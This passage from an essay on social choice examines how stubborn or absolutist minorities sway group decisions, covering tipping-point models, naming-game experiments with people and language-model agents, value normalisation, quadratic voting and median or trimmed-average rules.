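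Finally, the majority must not have objections of its own. Taleb reports that close to 70% of the lamb Britain imports from New Zealand is halal, although practising Muslims are only 3% to 4% of the British population. New Zealand's exporters have other markets too, so British customers may not be the main reason the lamb is halal. Taleb expects halal food to spread less than kosher drinks have, because some people refuse to follow another religion's rules. When both sides refuse, no single product suits everyone, and the supplier has to sell both kinds or lose some customers.

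### Repeated majority votes in groups of three

In Taleb's family of four, one person's refusal decides for everyone. The physicist Serge Galam studied a weaker kind of influence, in which people who never change their minds can't impose their choice on others. *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) describes a large population that splits into random groups of three to discuss two options. In each group, the majority persuades the third person, unless that person is inflexible. Everyone then moves to a new random group, and the process repeats.

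Suppose a share p of the population currently supports the substitute, including a share a who will never give it up. After one round, its supporters come from three kinds of group:

1. All three members already support it. This has probability p³.
2. Two support it and persuade the third. This has probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three end up as supporters.
3. Only one supports it. This has probability 3p(1 − p)², but she remains a supporter only if she is inflexible, which has probability a/p. She is also only a third of her group, so this case contributes a(1 − p)².

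The new level of support is therefore p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + a(1 − p)². Subtracting p gives the change in one round, which factors into (1 − p)(2p² − (1 + a)p + a). Support stops changing when either factor is zero. The first is zero when everyone supports the substitute. The second is zero at

p = [1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²)] / 4.

The larger solution is a tipping point. If support starts below it, support moves towards the smaller solution and settles there. If support starts above it, support grows until everyone agrees.

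| Share who never give up the substitute | Level at which its support settles | Support it needs to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 43.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Above 17.2% | Everyone supports it | None beyond the inflexible members |

The two solutions meet when 1 − 6a + a² is zero, at a = 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that share, the expression under the square root is negative and neither solution exists. The substitute then gains support in every round, even if nobody except the inflexible members supports it at first. With three absolutists in a population of 100, it would gain almost nothing, but with 18 it would eventually win over everybody. (The equation describes a large population, so chance could change the result among only 100 people.)

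Support for the substitute can grow slowly. With an inflexible share of 20% and no other supporters at first, the substitute takes 15 rounds to win a majority and 21 to win everyone. With an inflexible share of 18%, its support grows by only about 0.4 percentage points per round when that support is near 30%.

An inflexible person in this model is anyone whom nobody can persuade to change their view, whether or not they are an absolutist. A pacifist might abandon pacifism after a good argument, while someone with a mild taste for tea might never switch to coffee. The model therefore applies to absolutists only as far as they also resist persuasion.

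The tipping point also depends on how groups settle ties. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) explains that, in groups with an even number of members, a shared prejudice about which side should win a tie splits the 50% tipping point into two, one above 50% and one below. For example, if groups of four settle every tie in favour of the substitute, the substitute takes over from any starting support above about 23%, even if everyone is open to persuasion.

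Taleb argues from such thresholds that decentralisation can limit a stubborn minority's dominance. If the minority's share varies between states around an average of 3%, and 3% is enough to dominate, it will dominate only some of the states, but would dominate all of them if they merged. This holds only if the average reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is Galam and Jacobs's 17.2%, and the inflexible share is 8% in half of a country's towns and 20% in the other half. The towns with 20% would tip to the minority's side if kept apart, but if all the towns mixed freely, the share would be 14% everywhere and none would tip.

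### Inflexible people on both sides

If both sides have the same share of inflexible members, the tipping point returns to 50% and the initial majority keeps its lead, but it can no longer win over everyone. With 15% on each side, the majority settles at about 82%. Once each side has more than 25%, support moves towards an even split, whatever it was at the start.

Small differences in the share of inflexible members strongly affect the outcome. If 17% of members are inflexible on one side and 15% on the other, the first side wins from any starting support above 47%. If its lead in inflexible members exceeds about 5.5 percentage points, it always wins a majority, whatever its starting support. Against opponents with 15%, that takes only a few points more than the 17.2% it would need if they had no inflexible members. A group worried about a determined minority can therefore protect itself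 with a nearly equal number of equally stubborn people on the other side, though neither set of people would be open to a good argument.

### Changing an established convention

Committed minorities can also change *conventions*, which are patterns of behaviour that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Researchers often study conventions with the *naming game*, in which pairs of people try to use the same word for something.

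Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a model in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of her opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop any other opinion. If not, the listener adds it to her own. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority who hold A and never change.

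The tipping point was a minority of about 9.8% of the population. In a very large population with a smaller minority, most people continue to hold only B, and about 65% still do just below the threshold. Above it, everyone adopts A. In a finite population, chance meetings eventually bring everyone to A even below the threshold, but the expected wait grows exponentially with population size. Above the threshold, the wait grows only with the logarithm of population size, so squaring the population roughly doubles it.

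Xie and colleagues suggest a historical parallel in the American civil-rights movement, which began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. This is very weak evidence, because it is a single case and a group's share of the population isn't the share who campaign and never give in.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found a higher threshold in an experiment with people, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs chose, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

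In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of participants, an average of only 6% of the others used the new name in the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the larger minority succeeded. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%.

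Ten groups are enough to show that there was a tipping point but, as Centola and colleagues emphasise, not that it is 25% in other settings. The participants also had no reason to care which name they used for a face. People who think the old convention is better, or are attached to it, may hold out longer. Centola and colleagues' theoretical model predicts that a bias towards the old convention would raise the threshold only slightly, but they didn't test this on people.

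### Committed minorities among language models

AI agents can play the same game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, built populations from four language models released in 2023 and 2024. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included a record of its last few interactions but no mention of a wider population.

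Every population settled on a shared letter. When the choice was between Q and M, individual agents with no history showed no clear preference, but the populations settled on M more often. The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
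|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With Llama 3.1, agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents. With Llama 2, replacing M required a committed majority. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs with a shorter memory, so comparisons between models are rough.

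Later work found a similar spread. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) estimated thresholds for large populations and many pairs of words. For one pair, a committed 3% was enough to change the convention in one direction, but changing it in the other direction took more than 63%. The threshold also depended on population size, except in large populations. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small models and could estimate a threshold for seven. Two tipped at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, so none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. In two other models, even a committed 40% did not change the convention.

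Some critics argue that language models in these games may only be repeating experiments from their training data. The models are unlikely to be simply copying the human result, since their thresholds range from nothing to two thirds. But Bin Tareaf found another reason to doubt that the agents negotiate as people do. Several of his models agreed on the first name in the list from the first interaction. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, most of them still settled on a shared name but took longer, which suggests that much of the agreement came from a common preference for certain names. All these results also come from models well behind today's best, so they are poor evidence of how current systems would behave.

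### Why the thresholds differ

Part of the difference comes from how much it takes to convert someone. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, a person who hears A once keeps it in mind alongside B, and hearing it again can make her drop B. In Galam and Jacobs's model, she has to meet two supporters of A in the same group of three. If she meets them in separate groups, she forgets the first before she meets the second.

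Centola and colleagues assume that people choose the name that would have matched most often in the interactions they remember. If 25% of people use a new name, someone who remembers three interactions has about a 16% chance of having met it in at least two of them, while someone who remembers twelve has only a 1.4% chance of having met it in at least seven. A longer memory therefore protects the old convention. Centola and colleagues estimated that their participants used about 12 past interactions, which gives a threshold of 24.3% for a large population in their model.

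The threshold also depends on the rest of the population. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the naming game's threshold ranges from 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that a smaller minority is enough when the uncommitted people hold more varied opinions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold also varies with who meets whom and how much people move around. Among the language models, some conventions attracted the population much more strongly than others. There is therefore no reason to expect one figure, such as 10% or 25%, to hold for moral minorities in general.

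### Opinions, conventions and ballots

None of these thresholds is the share needed to win a single ballot. In one majority vote, 18 absolutists among 100 people lose however stubborn they are, and they have no formal veto. Their refusal matters only if other people adapt to it before the vote.

The date of the ballot can therefore decide the result. By Galam and Jacobs's figures, if 20% of people never give up the substitute and nobody else supports it at first, it has 30% support after five rounds of discussion, too little to win a vote, and 53% after fifteen, enough to win. They note that fifteen rounds may take many months, longer than most campaigns.

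Even then, the substitute wins only if people vote for the opinion they have picked up. The flexible people in the model have no interests of their own and adopt whatever most of their group thinks. In the medicine example, though, discussion doesn't make the substitute worth more to the other 97 people. Some might praise it in company to avoid an argument and then vote for the cheap medicine in secret. People gain by matching others when they follow a convention, but a secret ballot doesn't reward matching, so a minority large enough to change what people say or buy may still be too small to change how they vote.

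## Rescaled values and vote budgets that give everyone equal influence

Some rules count strength of feeling, which majority rule ignores, but limit how much of it each person can express. A plain sum of values has no such limit. A group can rescale everyone's values to a common size before adding them, or give each person an equal budget of votes to spread over several issues. In the medicine example, either method normally stops three absolutists from overruling the other 97, but the result depends heavily on which options or issues are included.

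### Range and variance normalisation

*Range normalisation* sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and places the others proportionally between them. *Variance normalisation* gives everyone's values the same spread. It subtracts a person's average value from each of her values and divides the results by her *standard deviation*, which is the square root of her values' average squared distance from their average.

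The 97 others value the three options at 10, 7 and 0, with an average of 5.67 and a standard deviation of 4.19. An absolutist with a penalty M of a million values them at −999,990, 7 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 471,000.

| Option | Others, range | Absolutists, range | Others, variance | Absolutists, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap medicine | 1 | 0 | 1.03 | −1.41 |
| B: substitute | 0.7 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
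| C: no medicine | 0 | 0.999993 | −1.35 | 0.71 |

With three absolutists, range normalisation gives A 97 points and B 70.9, so the group buys the cheap medicine. Each absolutist prefers B to A by 1 point, and each of the others prefers A to B by 0.3. With k absolutists in the group of 100, B wins when k > 0.3 × (100 − k), or k > 23.08. A wins by 77 to 76.9 with 23 absolutists, and B wins by 77.2 to 76 with 24.

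Under variance normalisation, the gap between A and B is 2.12 for an absolutist and 0.716 for anyone else. If k of the 100 people are absolutists, B wins when 2.12k exceeds 0.716 × (100 − k). This happens when k is above 25.2, so B needs at least 26 absolutists to win.

Once M reaches 10, an absolutist's range scores are the lowest possible for A and the highest possible for B, so raising M further doesn't change them. She then has as much influence as someone with a penalty of 13 under a plain sum. People with penalties a little below 13 gain influence from rescaling. If M is 10, for example, rescaling lowers the deciding share from 30% to 23%.

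Rescaling also takes away most of absolutists' influence on everything else. When M is a million, the prohibition takes up nearly all of an absolutist's range, so her scores for the substitute and no medicine differ by only 0.000007 points, although she needs medicine as much as anyone. A single member who preferred no medicine to the substitute by a tenth of her range would outweigh 14,000 such absolutists.

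### The case for equal influence

Economists call the rule that ranks options by their sum of range-normalised values *relative utilitarianism*. One argument for it starts from a theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator and satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The last condition requires the group's ranking of the available options to depend only on people's preferences among those options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the group respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weakened conditions.

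Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from Pearce to show why Arrow's independence condition is too strict. Four of five children would get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under another. The fifth child would die of a painful illness under the first option and recover under the second. If we look only at these two options, we see that four children prefer the first and one prefers the second. To see how little the four would lose under the second, we have to compare the missing toy with something else, such as their own deaths. Range normalisation takes this comparison into account if the options include, for each of the four, one in which that child dies.

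Giving everyone's values the same range is only one way to treat people equally. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes the economist Amartya Sen's objection that it would be just as symmetrical to set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's values sum to 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that when moral theories share no common scale, the best way to give them an equal say is to scale their values to equal variance.

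They offer two arguments for variance normalisation. The first treats a theory's values for the options as the coordinates of a point. A theory that values every option equally has no influence on the choice, so they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point that represents such a theory. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how a person will divide her credence among theories. A tiny increase in her credence in one theory then improves the expected result, measured by that theory's values. They argue that this improvement should be the same size for every theory, which only variance normalisation achieves.

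Equal say is a more compelling ideal for people than for theories because, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They defend equal say between theories only as a way to reach an unbiased decision when nobody can say how the theories' stakes compare.

### Which options are on the list

If the group removes option C, no medicine, from the list, everyone scores one medicine at 1 and the other at 0. Range normalisation then gives the same result as a majority vote, so securing the substitute takes 51 absolutists instead of 24. C could never win, because everyone prefers the substitute to no medicine, but listing it more than halves the number of absolutists needed. Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or removing such options can change the result, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024).

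An official who wants to help the three absolutists can make them win by listing a bad enough option. Suppose the official adds a fourth option, D, a toxic medicine that everyone values at −90. The other members' values now range over 100 units instead of 10, so the 3 units each of them loses by switching from A to B shrink to 0.03 points. The absolutists' scores for A and B stay at 0 and 1. The totals are 97 for A and 97.09 for B, so adding D makes the group buy the substitute, even though nobody wants D. Variance normalisation would require four absolutists. In general, if the other members' values span R units, the deciding share is 3/(R + 3).

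Peitler and Schlag prove that some dependence on other options is unavoidable. They require the group's ranking of gambles to follow the Pareto principle, treat people anonymously and satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which define expected utility preferences. No rule that meets these requirements can satisfy both Arrow's independence condition and *menu independence*, the condition that removing an option never changes the ranking of those that remain.

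They then weaken these two conditions one at a time. If the group keeps Arrow's condition and relaxes menu independence, it must rescale over the options currently available. Even then, removing an option makes no difference if each person is indifferent between that option and some gamble among the remaining ones. This guarantee doesn't cover C or D, because most members consider them worse than both medicines. If the group instead keeps menu independence and relaxes Arrow's condition, it must rescale over everything that could have been an option.

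This second approach stops officials from manipulating the list, but it can bring back fanaticism. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Sophie can lie to a murderer to save her family. She has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. The ban puts nearly all acts into two classes, right and wrong, with little difference within each class. One lie therefore covers almost the whole range of the absolutist theory, while saving a family covers almost none of the utilitarian range. Under this approach, Sophie must tell the truth even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

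The same thing happens in the medicine example if people rescale their values over everything they can imagine. If the other members' values span 3 billion units, one absolutist outweighs almost a billion of them. She would have less influence if she thought a thousand violations were a thousand times as bad as one, because one violation would then take up only a small part of her range.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale over the available options, partly because nobody can survey all the conceivable ones. They accept that removing an option may then change the result.

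### A person who values only one option

In 2025, the AI alignment researcher Thomas Cederborg described a person who gains enormous influence from variance normalisation without caring very much about anything. This person values exactly one of N options, say at 1, and is indifferent among the rest, which she values at 0.

1. Her average value is 1/N.
2. Her variance is (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or (N − 1)/N², so her standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N.
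3. Her favourite option is 1 − 1/N above the average. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives √(N − 1), which is about √N when N is large.

The result depends only on how rare the option is among the alternatives, so it would be the same whether she valued her favourite at 0.01 or a million.

Now suppose 8 billion other people agree on which half of the options is good and which half is bad. Variance normalisation gives each good option a score of 1 from each of them and each bad option −1. If the lone person's favourite is one of the bad options, it wins once √N exceeds 16 billion, because each of the others scores it 2 points below a good option. That requires about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Just 68 yes-or-no questions are enough to produce that many if every combination of answers counts as an option.

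Narrow prohibitions have the same advantage. If an absolute ban covers a fraction q of the options, the gap between a permitted and a forbidden option is 1/√(q(1 − q)). In the medicine example q is a third, which gives the 2.12 used above. A ban on half of all options gives a gap of 2, while a ban on one option in a million gives a gap of 1,000. People who forbid very little can therefore enforce their ban much more easily than people who forbid a lot.

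MacAskill and colleagues give each option a weight, or *measure*, so that dividing one option into several doesn't affect the result. This stops someone from gaining influence by listing the same medicine in ten colours. But a person whose favourite has a tiny weight still has a very high peak in their rescaled values. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that duplicating an option can still change the variance. He also endorses Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues don't justify the weights.

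Range normalisation limits Cederborg's person to one point, like everybody else. A third method makes the problem worse. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving each moral theory the same total score to distribute among the available options, as in elections where voters can give several votes to one candidate. If everyone in the medicine example scores their worst option at 0, this method takes 27 absolutists, about as many as the other methods. But Cederborg's person can put her whole total on one option, while the 8 billion others have to spread theirs over half of all the options. She then needs only about 16 billion options to win, which 34 yes-or-no questions are enough to produce.

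### Ignoring what is at stake

Baker accepts that normalisation avoids fanaticism, but argues that it unacceptably ignores what is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in need and in Dudeism, a self-described religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. She should presumably put far more of her time and money into helping people than into bowling. Yet normalisation gives the two views equal influence on her choices.

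MacAskill and colleagues can reply that if two theories share no scale, there is no fact about which has more at stake. This is reasonable for theories that really are incomparable, but it seems wrong about Singer and Dudeism. It is even less convincing when applied to people. If the only options are the two in the toy example, normalisation gives a dying child the same range as a child who loses one toy, so the four children who want the extra toy win.

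Baker also concedes too much, because variance normalisation lets Cederborg's person outvote billions and range normalisation requires Sophie to obey a theory she almost certainly rejects. Normalisation reliably limits absolutists only when there are few options and nobody has chosen the options to favour absolutists.

Gustafsson raises a different problem, about choices made over time. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She doesn't yet know which. If the argument favours the first theory, she will choose between a risky act, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe act, worth 4 on both. If it favours the second theory, she will face the same choice with the theories' values swapped.

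With two options, range and variance normalisation both follow the theory in which she has more credence, so she will choose the risky act either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe act is worth 4. The same holds for the second theory. She therefore follows a plan that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously, and showing this requires no comparison between the theories.

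She could avoid the mistake by rescaling over whole plans at the start. But her later choice would then depend on options no longer open to her, which Gustafsson considers implausible. He argues that any method that does not compare values between theories faces one of these two problems.

Groups can make a similar mistake. Suppose 100 people face two proposals. Each proposal gives 60 people 1 unit and takes 3 units from the other 40, and nobody loses from both. If the group rescales and adds people's values separately for each proposal, both pass by 60 to 40. But 80 people gain 1 unit from one proposal and lose 3 from the other, so they would prefer to reject both. If each person instead has two votes to divide between the proposals, each of the 80 can cast both votes against the proposal that harms her. Each proposal then gets 80 votes against and at most 40 in favour.

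### Storable votes and quadratic voting

Vote budgets also make it harder to gain from exaggerating. Under range normalisation with 24 absolutists, the other 76 people can defeat the substitute by pretending it is worth nothing to them, which makes the scores 76 for the cheap medicine and 24 for the substitute. Casella and Sanchez (2022) note this weakness of relative utilitarianism in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* and argue that a shared budget partly solves it, because points spent on one issue aren't available for another.

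With *storable votes*, each person has a fixed number of votes to distribute over several yes-or-no issues, and the side with more votes wins each issue. *Quadratic voting* makes it harder to concentrate votes on one issue. Casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and ten use 100. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single issue or one vote on each of 100 issues.

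In the medicine example, three absolutists with 100 credits each can cast at most 30 votes in total, whether M is 11 or 11 million. If people can cast only whole votes, the absolutists win if at most 29 of the 97 others spend one credit each on the cheap medicine. If all 97 do, the others win 97 to 30. If people can cast fractions of a vote, the 97 opponents need 0.31 votes each to match the absolutists, which takes less than a tenth of a credit each. The absolutists can therefore win only if the others barely care about the outcome.

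The others spend less on the medicine when there are more issues. If the 97 divide their credits equally among m issues, each casts 10/√m votes on the medicine. The absolutists win if their 30 votes exceed the others' 970/√m, which requires at least 1,046 issues. With storable votes and a budget of one vote per issue each, every absolutist can cast m votes on the medicine against one from each of the others, so 33 issues are enough.

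The difference also matters in the town from the package voting example, where each of three proposals is absolutely unacceptable to a different 20 voters and the other 40 support all three. If everyone has three storable votes, the 20 voters who object to a proposal cast all 60 of their votes against it. If the 40 supporters spread their votes evenly, they cast only 40 for each proposal, so all three fail. The objectors get the same result as they could have by trading votes, without having to trust each other's promises. But the supporters could save one proposal by putting all 120 of their votes on it.

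With quadratic voting and 100 credits each, the 20 objectors cast 200 votes against a proposal. The 40 supporters cast about 5.8 votes each on every proposal, or 231 in total, so all three pass.

In each case, an absolutist who puts her whole budget on one issue gives up her influence on all the others. If she has only one absolute commitment, she will gladly accept this. Someone with several absolute commitments has to divide her votes among them and may lose on every one.

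### Buying votes with money

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, study a version in which people buy votes on a single issue with money, and n votes cost n². A sensible voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. Its worth is the value she places on winning, multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. The next vote costs roughly 2n, so if everyone has the same chance of changing the result, a voter with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes, and the side with more total value wins. The price is squared because no other pricing rule has this property.

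Lalley and Weyl show that the chance that an extra vote changes the outcome isn't always the same for everyone. In a large group that favours one side on balance, most people buy very few votes each, and these add up to roughly the same total however large the group is. One person with a very strong preference for the losing side can then buy enough votes to overturn the result alone, provided that a small change in the vote total can switch the outcome. Only the very few people with the most extreme preferences do this. The chance that a group of N people contains one of them is proportional to 1/N, so the expected loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows. They conclude that quadratic voting with money is efficient in large groups.

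Their proof assumes that there is a limit to how much anyone cares and that people's values are independent random draws, so it doesn't cover a group known to include people who would pay everything they have. Suppose one unit of value in the medicine example is worth $1. Each of the 97 would pay at most $3 to keep the cheap medicine. That buys 1.73 votes, so together they would cast at most 168. Three absolutists can guarantee victory by paying about $3,140 each, and one can do so alone for about $28,200. They would probably need much less, since most people would expect their own votes to make no difference and wouldn't spend $3. An absolutist with no savings couldn't do this, however strong her convictions.

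Equal credits remove the effect of wealth, but also part of the information that money provides. A voter gives up nothing outside the ballot when she spends credits, so her votes show only which issues matter more to her than others. Someone who cares little about any of the issues has as much influence as someone whose life depends on several of them. This is Baker's objection again. The efficiency result for money also doesn't carry over to credits.

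### A test on Californian voters

Casella and Sanchez tested both kinds of budget on 647 Californians they recruited online in May 2016. The participants voted on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot. These covered bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. The participants also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them. The votes weren't binding, but the researchers promised that if a proposal passed, they would give $250 to an organisation working for it.

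One group received a bonus vote to add to their ordinary vote on any one proposal. The other used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which people could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2. All four results matched those under majority voting. The researchers then drew 10,000 random electorates from each group's answers and tried several assumptions about how people choose their votes. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 35% of the electorates with bonus votes and 30% of those with quadratic voting.

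They judged the results by how many points the winning sides had assigned to the proposals. On a scale where random decisions score 0% and the best possible decisions 100%, bonus votes scored 85%, against 71% for majority voting in the same group. Quadratic voting scored 98%, against 94% for majority voting in its group. These differences weren't statistically significant. When the simulations used people's actual votes, bonus votes lowered the winning sides' total points in 28% of the electorates where a minority won at least one vote, and quadratic voting did so in 36%.

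Part of the reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. Under quadratic voting, 40% of participants chose the single heavy vote, although their own points implied that only 24% should have. A group that can't tell absolutists from people who like casting a heavy vote may want a low limit on how much weight one person can put on a proposal. In this experiment, nobody's vote on a proposal could count for more than two ordinary votes. With the same limit in the medicine example, it would take 34 absolutists to win if everyone else cast one ordinary vote for the cheap medicine.

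## Rankings, medians and trimmed averages

Other rules limit extreme demands by discarding information about their size. *Borda counting* uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. The *highest median* rule ranks each option by its middle score. A *trimmed average* drops an option's highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest.

The table shows how many absolutists in a group of 100 are enough to make it choose the costlier substitute (B) over the cheap medicine (A) when the absolutists' penalty M for the forbidden ingredient is very large.

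| Rule | Absolutists needed |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 |
| Average with 10% trimmed at each end | 11 |
| Borda counting | 34 |
| Highest median | 50 |
| Majority vote between A and B | 51 |

### Borda counting

Under Borda counting, an option gets one point from each person for every option she ranks below it, so with three options, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The 97 others rank A first, B second and C (no medicine) last. The three absolutists rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 194 points, B 103 and C 3.

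With k absolutists, A gets 2 × (100 − k) points and B gets 100 + k, so B wins when 3k is more than 100. With 34 absolutists, B beats A by 134 to 132, although the other 66 people all rank A first. Borda counting therefore lacks what *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* calls majority consistency, the property that an option most voters rank first always wins.

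Absolutists need fewer than half the votes because they put C between the two medicines. Each of their ballots puts B two points ahead of A, while everyone else's puts A only one point ahead of B. In effect, the number of options a voter ranks between two others serves as an estimate of how much the voter cares about the choice between those two. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) describes how the mathematician Laplace justified the points in this way. He assumed that each judge has a score in mind for every option, anywhere between zero and some maximum, but reveals only a ranking. He then calculated the average score for each place in the ranking and found that the averages rise in equal steps, as Borda points do. The estimate is crude, since an absolutist's ballot is the same whether M is 11 or 11 million.

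The guess also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an official adds 31 useless medicines without the ingredient, making 34 options. The other 97 people still rank A first and B second, but the three absolutists now rank A last, 33 places below B. The absolutists' ballots put B ahead by 3 × 33, or 99 points, while the other ballots put A ahead by only 97, so the absolutists win.

### The highest median

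With three absolutists, A's scores are 97 tens and three very low numbers, so its median is 10. B's median is 7, so A wins. Raising M only lowers scores already at the bottom of the list, so the median doesn't change. Finding the median requires knowing only which of two scores is higher, so the rule can also use lexical pairs without turning them into single numbers.

With 51 absolutists, A's median is 10 − M and B wins. With 50, A has two middle scores, 10 and 10 − M. Szabo and colleagues average the two, while Balinski and Laraki take the lower one. If M is large, 50 absolutists are enough for B to win under either method.

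Balinski and Laraki use the median in a voting method called *majority judgment*. Voters grade every option on a shared scale, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject, and the option with the highest median grade wins. If two options tie, the vote counters keep removing one median grade from each and comparing the new medians until one is ahead. An absolutist can give the cheap medicine the lowest grade, but so can someone who just thinks the medicine is bad.

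In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) present majority judgment as a possible solution to Dahl's problem of the intense minority. In one of their examples, four of seven voters slightly prefer candidate X and the other three strongly prefer candidate Y.

| Candidate | Grades from the four who prefer X | Grades from the three who prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor | Fair, Poor, To Reject |
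| Y | Good, Fair, Poor, To Reject | Excellent, Very Good, Very Good |

X wins a majority vote by four to three, but X's median grade is Fair and Y's is Good, so Y wins under majority judgment. The minority can change the result because the majority disagree about how good the candidates are. In the medicine example, the 97 others all give A the same high score, so the absolutists cannot change the result.

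Balinski and Laraki proved that, apart from ties, their method agrees with majority rule whenever two options are *polarised*, meaning that for any two voters, neither grades both options higher than the other does. For example, if three voters grade X Excellent and Y Poor, while four grade X Fair and Y Good, Y wins under both rules. X would win by 23 points to 15 if each grade were worth one point more than the grade below it. The two medicines are also polarised, because everyone gives B the same score. Majority judgment therefore helps some intense minorities, but it does almost nothing for the absolutists in the medicine case.

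### Trimmed averages

To trim 10% at each end, the group drops the ten highest and ten lowest of an option's 100 scores and averages the other 80. If there are ten absolutists or fewer, the group drops all their scores for A, and A's average stays at 10. With 11, one of their scores remains and A's average falls to 10 − M/80, so B wins if M is above 240. If M is smaller, B needs more absolutists to win. When M is 100, for example, it needs 13, compared with four under a plain sum.

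Szabo and colleagues proved two general results about these rules:

- Theorem 14: an average with a share k trimmed at each end is not fanatical for groups of theories with a combined credence of k or less, but it is fanatical for any larger share.
- Theorem 15: the highest median is not fanatical for any share below one half.

A fanatical rule would let small additions dominate every possible starting point. The proofs that a rule resists fanaticism are therefore short, because they need only one starting point that small additions can't dominate. Suppose a single theory has all the credence and gives two acts scores of 1 and 0. We then add other theories with a combined credence of at most k. The original theory still has more than half the credence, so it always supplies the median. Trimming removes all the new theories, because their scores are at the ends of the list and their combined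 credence is at most k. If a new theory has more than k, it survives the trimming and can dominate by raising its stakes, as it can under a plain sum.

A small group can still decide a close contest under a rule that isn't fanatical. Suppose 49 of the other members score A at 10, the remaining 48 score it at 6, and everyone scores B at 7. Without the absolutists, A's median is 10 and A wins. The three absolutists lower it to 6, so B wins. Three people who mildly disliked A and scored it at 6 would have had the same effect.

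Trimming also works differently for one person with several moral theories, because Szabo and colleagues' rule removes a theory entirely or not at all. If someone has 11% credence in a ban on the ingredient, the credence is too high for the ban to be trimmed, so the ban keeps all its weight and B wins once M exceeds about 27. In a group with 11 absolutists, the rule removes ten of their scores for A, and M has to exceed 240 for B to win.

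Statisticians measure the same kind of resistance with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move an estimate as far as they like. Out of 100 numbers, they would have to replace one for the mean, 11 for the 10% trimmed mean and 50 for the median, which are also the numbers of absolutists needed when M has no upper limit. Statisticians often have good reason to suspect that an extreme number is an error, but an absolutist's extreme score may accurately express what she believes.

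### When exaggeration pays

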